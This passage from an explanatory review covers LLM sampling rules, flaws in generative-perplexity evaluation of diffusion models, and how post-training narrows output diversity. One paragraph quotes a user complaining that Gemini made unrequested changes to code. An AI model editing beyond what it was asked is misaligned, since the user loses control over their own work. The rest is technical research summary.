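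The third piece of evidence, from creative writing judged by GPT-4 Turbo, was weaker. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the min-p paper tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for plain sampling. The paper also reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.0 percent rather than 50.1) but the lower of two for top-p (50.1 rather than 50.4). The revised version gives top-p's higher score. Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, which was based on a text search with many false matches.

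On this evidence, min-p makes high temperatures safer to use. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that it may sometimes help at high temperatures, but note that the text is worse at those temperatures anyway. They suspect that all the common sampling rules perform about equally well when tuned equally, but say more research is needed to confirm this.

### What a cutoff can't recover

If the common rules perform about equally well, the model's probabilities may be the limiting factor. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They considered every possible cutoff, meaning any rule that keeps some number of the most probable next tokens. The number can change in any way from step to step, so the results apply to top-k, top-p, min-p and any future variation on them.

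A token is valid if it can lead to at least one acceptable text. A cutoff works perfectly only if the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one, a condition Banayeeanzade and colleagues call order calibration. They score a cutoff by its precision, the fraction of kept tokens that are valid, and its recall, the fraction of all valid continuations that remain possible. Suppose the six most likely tokens are, in order, valid, valid, invalid, valid, invalid and valid, and each valid one leads to the same number of acceptable texts.

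| Tokens kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

No cutoff achieves both a precision and a recall of 1. A stricter rule loses good options and a looser one admits bad ones.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested how real models rank their tokens by trying many next tokens, some ranked very low, in unfinished stories and other open-ended answers. They completed each text with greedy decoding and asked another model to judge whether the result was acceptable. In one story by a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, precision fell sharply after the first few tokens, while recall was still rising slowly tens of thousands of places further down the ranking. Good and bad tokens were mixed through most of the ranking. When they extended the test to two and then three steps, even the best possible cutoffs did worse.

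Larger models were only slightly better. Across nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 models, recall at a precision of 0.8 stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size. These averages come from only three positions and prompts. The validity labels are approximate because they depend on a model's judgement of one completion. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues checked the judge against human annotators, and got similar results when they sampled the completions.

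Small losses compound over a long text. If a 200-token text is to be acceptable 90 percent of the time, and every step carries the same risk, each step has to be right 99.95 percent of the time. The cutoff must therefore be very strict at almost every step. If this strictness removes a fifth of the valid continuations at 20 different points, only 1.2 percent of the acceptable texts remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that at m or more positions, high precision always means losing some fixed fraction of the valid continuations. Then any cutoff that produces acceptable text with a probability of at least 1 − δ satisfies

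recall ≤ (1 − δ)^(−C) × e^(−cm)

where c and C are positive constants. Recall therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of such positions grows.

There may be more than 10³⁰ acceptable stories for a given prompt, and even 1 percent of them would be far more than anyone could read. Low recall is therefore a serious problem only if the missing stories differ in interesting ways from those that remain.

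In one experiment, they built a filter that kept only tokens already labelled valid, whatever their rank, and used it for the first two tokens of each text. They compared it with ordinary rules, each set as diverse as it could be while still giving at least 80 percent acceptable text. The average embedding distance between texts was 0.40 with the filter, 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p and 0.25 with top-p or no truncation. Including the valid tokens that other rules miss did make the texts more varied, but the advantage over top-k was small compared with the variation between tests.

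### Sharp peaks and long tails

Even a model that ranked every valid token above every invalid one would face the trade-off, because it could still give nearly all the probability to a few valid tokens and very little to the other valid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of shape calibration. When they asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, it kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile". Raising the temperature moves probability away from the most likely token, but much of it goes to invalid tokens because there are so many of them.

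Suppose the two most probable tokens at each step are the only valid ones. Each token is r times as probable as the one ranked above it, so the invalid tokens together hold r² of the probability. To keep this at 1 percent, r must be 0.1, which leaves the second valid token with about 9 percent. The effective number of valid choices is then 1.36, compared with 2 if both were equally probable. After ten such steps, the text is valid 90 percent of the time, but the effective number of valid texts is 21 out of a possible 1,024.

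Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the probabilities fall off geometrically and the valid tokens come first. They define diversity as the effective number of valid texts divided by the total number, and show that it shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that offer a choice. If the text must almost always be valid, diversity is at most about (1/2)^n, where n is the number of such steps.

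The tests used tasks where every valid answer could be listed. When asked for a string of random digits, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct strongly favoured a few strings, although every string of the right length was equally acceptable. Raising the temperature made the strings more varied but also produced more invalid output. The trade-off was worse for four-digit strings than for two-digit ones.

In another test, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state. They built a special cutoff that knew how many tokens were valid at each step, but not which ones. With the right temperature, this cutoff produced only valid answers, evenly spread, so the model must have ranked the valid tokens first. Top-k, top-p and min-p did worse because none of them could find where the valid tokens ended in that ranking. When the task was to produce random digits, even the special cutoff did not reach full diversity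 as easily, so the ranking was also part of the problem.

The proofs apply only to temperature and to rules that cut a ranked list, so decoders that use another signal might still avoid the trade-off. Such a signal could be a checker that recognises valid continuations or the predicted future entropy in Cao and colleagues' procedure. These signals take more computation than a simple cutoff, and someone has to build or train them for the task.

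### Sampling settings on current models

Developers of commercial models used to recommend adjusting the temperature. In guidance from 2025, Google Cloud suggested raising it if responses were too generic. Many current models no longer let users change this setting.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off. They can do that in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither setting is available for those two models. The restriction goes back at least to GPT-5. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1.

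Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, Anthropic removed these settings with Claude Opus 4.7. Moonshot AI's documentation for its Kimi models also says that users can't change the temperature or top-p on the newest model it lists. Moonshot fixes top-p at 0.95, so that model still uses truncation.

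Google moved more gradually. With Gemini 3, it recommended the default temperature of 1.0 in a note beside the control in AI Studio, and warned that lower values might affect reasoning. The warning fits Pipis and colleagues' finding that reasoning models loop more at low temperatures. A user who quoted the note in *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum, disagreed with the advice, complaining that at 1.0 the model made unrequested changes to code. Google has since deprecated the settings, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores them.

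For these models, users can no longer choose greedy decoding or raise the temperature for more variety. The choice of sampling rule now matters mainly to people who run open-weight models themselves and to the developers who set the defaults. OpenAI and Anthropic still let users adjust how much a model reasons before it answers, but this doesn't directly control how much its answers vary. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-6 Astra may use the same phrases across sessions. To avoid this, OpenAI suggests describing the desired writing style in the prompt.

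## Is low perplexity a sign of good text?

Text decoded greedily from GPT-2 had a much lower perplexity under GPT-2 than human text did, but it usually ended in a loop, so a model's low perplexity on its own output is a poor sign of quality. Researchers still compare diffusion language models by a closely related score, generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of the generated text under another model, usually GPT-2 Large.

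Researchers can't calculate a diffusion model's held-out perplexity exactly because the model can reach the same text by many routes. It starts with a fully masked or scrambled text and fills in or revises many tokens at each step. To write "New York", it might fill in "New" first, "York" first, or both at once, and the probability of "New York" is the sum of the probabilities of all three routes. If a model fills in 1,024 tokens over 64 steps, each text has more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible routes. Researchers can often calculate an upper bound on held-out perplexity instead, but the gap between the bound and the true value differs between designs. They can score samples from every design with another language model. Pynadath and colleagues consider GPT-2 Large a reasonable scorer because most of these research models train on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

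### The lowest possible score

Let R be the scoring model and x* the text with the highest probability under R, among texts of a fixed length. For any generator G,

average of −log R(x) over texts from G ≥ −log R(x*)

An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so no generator can score lower than one that always emits x*. A perfect copy of R scores higher because its average surprise is the entropy of R. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a perfect copy scores 3.13 and a generator that always emits the top token scores 2. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* gives this proof and also shows that the score falls steadily as a generator moves from copying R to always emitting x*. A generator that copies R half the time and emits the top token the other half scores 2.50.

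In *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect using an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before it. They gave several diffusion samplers the language's exact probabilities. Sharpening those probabilities lowered generative perplexity, even though they were already correct.

The score also depends on how closely the generator resembles the scorer. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) generated text with all four sizes of GPT-2 and scored it with GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 Large's own text scored 7.5, while text from the larger and more capable GPT-2 XL scored 8.5.

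### Word lists that score like trained models

Repetitive text gets low perplexity, so researchers usually also report within-text entropy, which is the unigram entropy of each text, averaged over the samples. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* tests whether the two numbers together are enough to identify good text. It uses four samplers that need no training, only counts of common tokens and phrases. The first draws each token independently from the most common ones. "Mirror" generates the first half of a text this way and then copies it. "Phrase bank" strings together common five-token phrases. "Periodic" lists the most common tokens in order of frequency and then repeats the list.

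| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Within-text entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 |
| Plaid, a trained diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 |
| Trained left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 |
| MDLM, a trained diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 |
| Mirror, 5,000 tokens | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 |
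| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 |
| Independent draws, 64 tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 |

Periodic-400 prints the same list every time, starting with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to of and a in". Yet it scores better than 11 of the 12 trained models in the comparison, and its within-text entropy is higher than real text's.

The list probably scores well because GPT-2 can predict the second pass by copying the first. If GPT-2 predicts the repeated tokens almost perfectly, an overall perplexity of 19.6 implies a perplexity of about 2,000 on the first 400 tokens. Shorter lists repeat more often within 1,024 tokens, and their perplexity is even lower. The shorter lists whose within-text entropy was in the range of the trained models had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14.

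Within-text entropy doesn't reveal a collapse in diversity because it is calculated for each text separately and then averaged. If all the texts are identical, the average equals the value for that one text. Kornhardt and colleagues took 3,000 real web texts and gradually replaced them with copies of a single text. Generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while within-text entropy stayed at about 5.44. *Open CDLM* selected one predictable passage with a varied vocabulary and copied it 512 times. The copies had a generative perplexity of 6.43, compared with 15.14 for a varied set of real texts, and their within-text entropy was higher.

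Averaging can also hide two opposite faults. In another *Open CDLM* test, 205 texts repeated themselves and 307 jumped between unrelated passages. The low entropy of the first group offset the high entropy of the second, so the average entropy was within 0.01 of the value for real text, while generative perplexity was 25 percent lower.

Generative perplexity is more informative when only trained models are compared. Among the 12 trained models in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the preferences of a large language model used as a judge. Adding the four untrained samplers reduced this to 0.46. A low score from a trained model therefore usually goes with more fluent text, but not necessarily with a more human-like range of texts. The trained model with the lowest score, CoBit-M at 19.3, had the worst average rank on six measures that compare a set of generated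 texts with a set of real ones.

Repetition can also lower the generative perplexity of text from trained models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, studied ELF, a family of diffusion models that feed each step's prediction of the finished text into the next step. More repetitive outputs had lower generative perplexity. Adjusting this feedback in one ELF model cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 7.28 to 4.48 percent and barely changed a grammar score, but it raised generative perplexity.

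### Two or three texts are enough

Two results from 2026 show that the problem isn't limited to perplexity and word frequencies. Suppose we plot every possible text as a point using two scores, such as its average surprise and its within-text entropy. A generator's average scores are a weighted average of these points, so they lie inside the smallest polygon that contains all the points. They therefore lie inside a triangle formed by three of the polygon's corners, each of which is a text. A generator that produces only those three texts, in the right proportions, has exactly the same average scores. *Open CDLM* proves this for generative perplexity and within-text entropy when all texts have the same length.

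The best trade-offs lie on the edge of the polygon, and a generator can reach them with only two texts. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves this for any two scores that rate one output at a time. Suppose one text has a perplexity of 4 and an entropy of 5.2, and another of the same length has a perplexity of 9 and an entropy of 5.6. A generator that alternates between them has a generative perplexity of 6 and an average entropy of 5.4. Judged by these scores, it looks like a fluent model with a normal vocabulary, even though it produces only two texts.

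Taking more samples doesn't solve this, because it only makes the estimates of the same two averages more precise. Neither a better scoring model nor human raters who judge texts one at a time would help, since a generator could repeat the text they rate highest. The proofs show only that these scores can't rule out such generators, not that training tends to produce them.

### Comparing whole curves

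Small changes in temperature can also reverse the rankings. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, at three combinations of temperatures between 0.875 and 1. The ranking by generative perplexity was completely different each time. Nearly all the within-text entropies were typical of real web text, so they showed no obvious sign of a problem. The table gives the values for 64 steps.

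| Combination | MDLM | Duo | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.42 at T = 0.925 | 5.57 at T = 1 | 5.33 at T = 0.875 |
| Second | 5.69 at T = 1 | 5.28 at T = 0.9 | 5.58 at T = 0.925 |
| Third | 5.32 at T = 0.9 | 5.57 at T = 1 | 5.62 at T = 0.95 |

Even the precision of the random numbers used for sampling can change perplexity. Amin and colleagues ran MDLM for 1,024 steps at a temperature of 1 and measured a generative perplexity of 107.1 with 64-bit random numbers, but 42.5 with 32-bit ones. Sampling with 32-bit numbers picks very unlikely tokens too rarely, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. This probably explains why MDLM scores 110.5 in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* and 42.25 in *Open CDLM*.

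Pynadath and colleagues recommend running each model at many temperatures and plotting generative perplexity against within-text entropy, so that models can be compared at the same entropy or the same perplexity. Duo did best when they matched the entropy of real text, and CANDI did best when they matched its perplexity. This is a clear improvement on comparing single settings, because a model can no longer score better just by running at a lower temperature.

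The method uses within-text entropy, but the identity behind it requires the entropy of the generator's distribution over whole texts. Pynadath and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that both entropies rank models the same way. They argue that within-text entropy approximates how much the token at each position varies between samples, and that this variation, summed over positions, is an upper bound on the entropy of whole texts.

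The approximation fails for a collapsed generator. Periodic-400 has a within-text entropy of 5.93, but every text has the same tokens in the same order, so the entropy of its whole texts is zero. The approximation also fails in the opposite direction for a generator that picks a word at random and fills the page with it. Its within-text entropy is zero, although its texts differ from one another.

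The assumption is more plausible when one model runs at several temperatures, because lowering the temperature usually lowers both entropies. It is riskier when comparing different models. CoBit-M has a lower generative perplexity than Plaid (19.3 against 20.7) and a higher within-text entropy (5.39 against 5.32), so by this reasoning it should be closer to the scorer's distribution. But its outputs are far more alike, with a Self-BLEU of 0.545 against 0.051 for Plaid. These figures come from single settings, but full curves would have the same problem, because within-text entropy doesn't measure differences between texts.

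Measuring the entropy of whole texts isn't practical, because a generator whose 1,024 samples are all different might be able to write a billion texts or 10³⁰. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* suggests measuring the entropy of the token at each position across samples, then dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of that entropy. This removes the advantage of printing the same text every time. But Mirror scores better on the corrected measure than any trained diffusion model in the comparison, because the correction counts the copied half of each text as new variation.

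### Comparing outputs as a group

A better approach is to compare outputs with each other. GroupEval, the method from Amin and colleagues, has a language model rate eight outputs for quality and sort the usable ones by content. If V of the n outputs are usable and a share pₖ of those fall into group k, the diversity score is

10 × (V ÷ n) × (−Σ pₖ log pₖ) ÷ log n

A set of eight outputs scores 10 if they all differ in content. It scores 3.33 if there are two kinds of content with four outputs each, or if four outputs are usable and different and the other four are unusable. A generator that can produce only two different texts can't score above 3.33, while MDLM scored between 6 and 9.

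Amin and colleagues used GroupEval to compare MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a model that other researchers had trained to write in fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct's generative perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower in all eight comparisons, but MDLM had higher quality ratings in seven and tied in the eighth. MDLM's outputs were also more diverse in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated passages of sensible sentences. Each comparison used only 40 outputs per model, and nobody has yet checked GroupEval thoroughly against human judgments.

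Sharpening MDLM with a temperature of 0.9 and 32-bit random numbers lowered its within-text entropy. At 16 steps, the entropy fell from 5.79 to 5.35, but the diversity score rose from 6.00 to 7.57 and the quality score from 3.85 to 4.36. More of the outputs were usable, and the usable ones covered more kinds of content. Judged by within-text entropy alone, the sharpened model would have seemed less diverse.

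Other measures, such as MAUVE, compare the generated texts with a set of real texts. MAUVE usually represents a text by the vector for its last token, so changes near the beginning may barely affect the score. SOL, from Kornhardt and colleagues, and Kernel Text Discrepancy, from *Open CDLM*, are newer measures that use the vectors for all the tokens. Kernel Text Discrepancy is close to zero for two sets of real texts, 0.246 for texts that repeat themselves, and 1.020 for copies of a single passage.

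SOL was lowest at temperatures of about 0.9 to 1 and rose on either side, so lowering the temperature indefinitely wouldn't improve it. Its rankings of eight combinations of GPT-2 models and decoding rules also matched human judgments of how human-like the text was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 using the best embedding model, compared with 0.88 for MAUVE. When both used the same GPT-2 embeddings, the correlations were much closer, at 0.88 and 0.86.

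*Hacking Generative Perplexity* proposes a measure based on compression, which doesn't need an embedding model. It fits one compressor to real text and another to generated text, then counts the extra bits each needs to encode the other's text. The real-text compressor needed only 0.050 extra bits per byte for ELF-M's text, but the compressor fitted to ELF-M's text needed 0.181 for real text. ELF-M's writing was therefore fairly realistic but left out much of the variety in real text. The compressors use less than three characters of context, so the measure can't detect whether a story or argument makes sense.

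None of these measures is enough alone. Another *Open CDLM* test replaced 13 tokens in the middle of every 128-token text with tokens from a different text. MAUVE hardly changed, from 0.960 to 0.958, but generative perplexity rose from 26.0 to 44.2, so perplexity can still help find local errors. Measures of whole collections can also understate rare failures. With Kernel Text Discrepancy, a fault in 1 percent of otherwise normal outputs has only one ten-thousandth of the effect it would have if every output had it.

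### What held-out perplexity still measures

Held-out perplexity is a sound measure of how well a model predicts human text. A model can't improve it by collapsing to a narrow set of outputs, since a model that could generate only one text would have infinite perplexity. For left-to-right models, it can be computed exactly.

For diffusion models, researchers have only an upper bound on perplexity. *Open CDLM* explains that if this bound is lower than a left-to-right model's exact perplexity, the diffusion model predicts the text better, but if the bound is higher, either model could be better. Two diffusion models can't be ranked with certainty by their bounds, since one bound may be looser than the other. For the diffusion model LangFlow, changing one setting in the calculation by 1 percent raised the estimated bound from 34.7 to 37.4 without any change to the model.

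Better prediction also doesn't guarantee better samples from a diffusion model. Amin and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.9 for three versions of MDLM, each at five different step counts. Held-out loss got worse in all 15 cases, while generative perplexity fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. The GroupEval ratings suggest that at least part of this fall reflected better text.

Their explanation is that the model chooses tokens independently when it fills them in at the same step, so it might combine "New" with "Angeles". Suppose two tokens, each with two equally likely values, should match 70 percent of the time, and the model fills them in together half the time and one after the other otherwise. Even if its predictions are perfect, the tokens match 50 percent of the time when filled in together and 70 percent when filled in one after the other, so the overall rate is 60 percent.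 Sharpening the prediction of the second token until the tokens match 90 percent of the time in the one-by-one cases raises the overall rate to the correct 70 percent, but makes that prediction less accurate.

Left-to-right models avoid this problem because they choose one token at a time. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 follows the model's distribution exactly, so held-out perplexity evaluates the same distribution that the samples come from.

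## Why do post-trained models vary little even at high temperature?

Post-training often narrows a model's output distribution so much that a higher temperature adds little useful variety. Part of this narrowing follows from the mathematics of reward training, which can sharpen the distribution in the same way as a low temperature.

### Reward training with a penalty

When developers train a model on preferences or automatic checks, they give each output x a reward r(x) and adjust the model to earn more reward on average. With nothing to restrain it, the model can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In practice that model has usually had instruction tuning already, but the argument is simplest if we treat it as the base model. If p is the base distribution and q is the trained one, training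 tries to maximise

average of r(x) under q − β × KL(q || p)

where β is the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define a new distribution

q\*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ β) ÷ Z, where Z = Σ p(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log q\*(x) − β log p(x) + β log Z. When we substitute this into the objective, the terms in log p cancel and leave

β log Z − β × KL(q || q\*)

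Only the second term depends on q. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the maximum is at q = q\*. The best possible result of the training is therefore the base distribution multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β) and rescaled.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two outputs, x and y, under this optimum:

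q\*(x) ÷ q\*(y) = (p(x) ÷ p(y)) × exp((r(x) − r(y)) ÷ β)

Small differences in reward can produce very large differences in probability. If the base model is equally likely to give either of two answers, rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 can make the first far more likely than the second after post-training.

| β | Probability of the better answer | Probability of the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
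| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | almost 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse comes from the training objective, not from a failure of the training algorithm. With a weak penalty, the optimum itself is concentrated on very few outputs, so a better algorithm would only reach it more accurately.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the base model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum. The two results are compatible because they use different standards for collapse. An answer with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ satisfies the proof but will almost certainly never be sampled. Even a temperature of 0.1 leaves every output possible. How much fifty sampled answers vary depends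 on how large β is compared with the differences in reward, which the proof doesn't address.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. Average reward does not depend on variety. If two answers each earn a reward of 1, a model that alternates between them has the same average as one that always gives the first.

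The formula also implies that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the base model. Suppose a checker gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every wrong one, and the base model uses one correct method nine times as often as another. The optimum keeps that nine-to-one ratio for any value of β. At the optimum, this training makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change how varied the correct ones are. If the correct answers do become less varied, something else must be the cause, such as a reward that favours some of them over others.

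### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters supply such a reward without intending to. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer the more conventional of two equally good responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the base model's log probability to measure how conventional a text is, and write the reward as

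r(x) = u(x) + a × log p(x)

where u(x) is the real usefulness of the response and *a* is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

q\*(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + a/β) × exp(u(x) ÷ β)

For equally useful answers, the last factor is the same, so their probabilities are proportional to their base probabilities raised to the power 1 + a/β. This is the temperature formula with T = 1 ÷ (1 + a/β). If *a* equals β, the power is 2 and the temperature is 0.5. Four equally good answers with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 then have probabilities of 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, as in the earlier cooling example. A user who samples at T = 1 gets these sharpened probabilities.

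The power applies to the probability of the whole text. Decoders can't apply it exactly, but training can approximate the result by adjusting next-token probabilities. Raising the temperature token by token won't generally reverse that adjustment.

Even an ideal decoder that could apply temperature to whole texts would face a trade-off. With *a* equal to β, a whole-text temperature of 2 turns q\* into p(x) × exp(u(x) ÷ 2β). This restores the base model's proportions among equally good answers but also weakens the effect of usefulness. If training had multiplied the odds of a good answer over a bad one by 100, the higher temperature would reduce that factor to 10.

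To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and measured the probability of each response under two base models. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. They estimated *a* at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When the difference in log probability between the two responses rose from one standard deviation below its average to one above, the predicted chance of preferring the first response rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

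They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and used five smaller models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. This evidence is weaker because the comparison didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people supplied the ratings in one dataset.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but it doesn't show how much this sharpens a real model. The estimates of *a* are for the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole text. For 100-token responses, a weight of 0.57 on the average is the same as 0.0057 on the total. If β is 0.1 on the same reward scale, this is equivalent to a temperature of about 0.95, which is hardly any sharpening. If β is 0.01, the equivalent temperature is about 0.64. Some of the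 preference may also be reasonable, since conventional wording can be clearer even when two responses are equally correct.

If people are biased toward conventional responses, measuring their preferences more accurately won't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of the reward would include this bias, and that the effect persists with more preference data.

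### Where the diversity is lost

Reward training can't be the whole explanation, because much of the loss of diversity can happen before it starts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Llama 3.1 70B and from Tulu 3, a set of post-trained versions of it. The base model scored 45.4 out of 100. The score fell to 20.8 after instruction tuning and to 10.8 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. About 70 percent of the loss came with instruction tuning, which uses no reward.

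Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made a much more detailed study of this kind. They used 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from three kinds of post-training:

- Think, a reasoning model, had instruction tuning on about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then reinforcement learning followed.
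- Instruct, which answers without written reasoning, went through the same three stages. Its instruction tuning began from the already tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There were six versions, with rewards for different kinds of task.

The 15 tasks included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For most tasks, Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts and sampled 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They removed any written reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows how the average embedding distance between answers changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

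| Model | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came during instruction tuning. Instruct started that stage from the narrowed Think model, so the broader data restored some diversity, a median of 40 percent of what Think had lost. DPO then removed much of it. On summaries of news articles from one dataset, for example, Instruct had lost 20 percent of the base model's diversity after instruction tuning, and it lost another 53 percentage points during DPO.

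This pattern makes sense because instruction tuning minimises log loss on the example responses, which pushes the model to cover whatever they contain. If the examples all come from two similar teachers, the model correctly learns a narrow distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* supports this interpretation, finding that instruction tuning has no built-in bias towards collapse. Depending on the model and the dataset, the outputs could be less or more diverse than the target, and tuning could move them towards it from either direction.

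However, broader data may not be enough to preserve diversity, because Think and Instruct finished with almost the same diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affected when and how sharply the models lost diversity, but not how much they had at the end. The study can't fully separate the effects of data and method, since the two models also had different starting points and used different preference pairs for DPO.

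The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity on average, even though their reinforcement learning had no KL penalty to oppose the pressure to collapse. This seems to conflict with the theory, but the likely reason is that training stopped far from the optimum. The base model answered 56 percent of grade-school mathematics problems correctly on its first attempt, and the RL-Zero models scored between 50 and 61 percent, compared with about 93 percent for Think. On stories, a judge model preferred RL-Zero to the base model only about half the time. Most of the RL-Zero models had changed too little to show what a strong reward does without a penalty.

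### More varied wording, less varied meaning

Across the 15 tasks, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi score for the 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On grade-school mathematics, Think scored only 1.3.

Wording often became more varied while content became less so. For stories, Think's length-corrected score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final Think model could therefore write 16 stories with varied wording but similar content. Some of the rise may come from less repetition within each story, since a base model that loops also scores badly on this measure. On grade-school mathematics, algebra and programming, Think's wording became less varied.

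A judge model preferred the stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity, one of its largest losses. Embedding distances can't show whether the missing answers expressed different opinions or the same opinion in different words. According to a contradiction classifier, pairs of Think's answers to these questions still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, but for Instruct agreement was more common. Contradictions could reflect a range of views or just inconsistency.

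Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning was making the answers uniform, perhaps by leading every attempt to the same conclusion. They put an empty reasoning section at the start of Think's response so that it would answer immediately. Accuracy fell from 93 to 75 percent on grade-school mathematics and from 77 to 49 percent on algebra, but the diversity of the answers stayed about the same or fell on most of the 15 tasks. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that changes made when the model is used can't restore the lost diversity.

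Summarisation is an exception in their detailed results. Without reasoning, the embedding distance between summaries roughly doubled on all three datasets, rising from 0.16 to 0.32 on one of them. Summary quality dropped sharply on the same datasets, so the extra variety may consist largely of worse summaries. The broader conclusion also goes further than the experiment supports. Turning off reasoning is only one possible change at the time of use, and its effects are weak evidence about those of other changes, such as a different prompt.

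### Wrong answers removed and right answers narrowed

A model that stops making mistakes will usually look less diverse, because there are many ways to be wrong. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the embedding distance among all outputs and among only the correct ones. The last column below divides the fall in distance among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs.

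| Task | All outputs, base to Instruct | Correct outputs, base to Instruct | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
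| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

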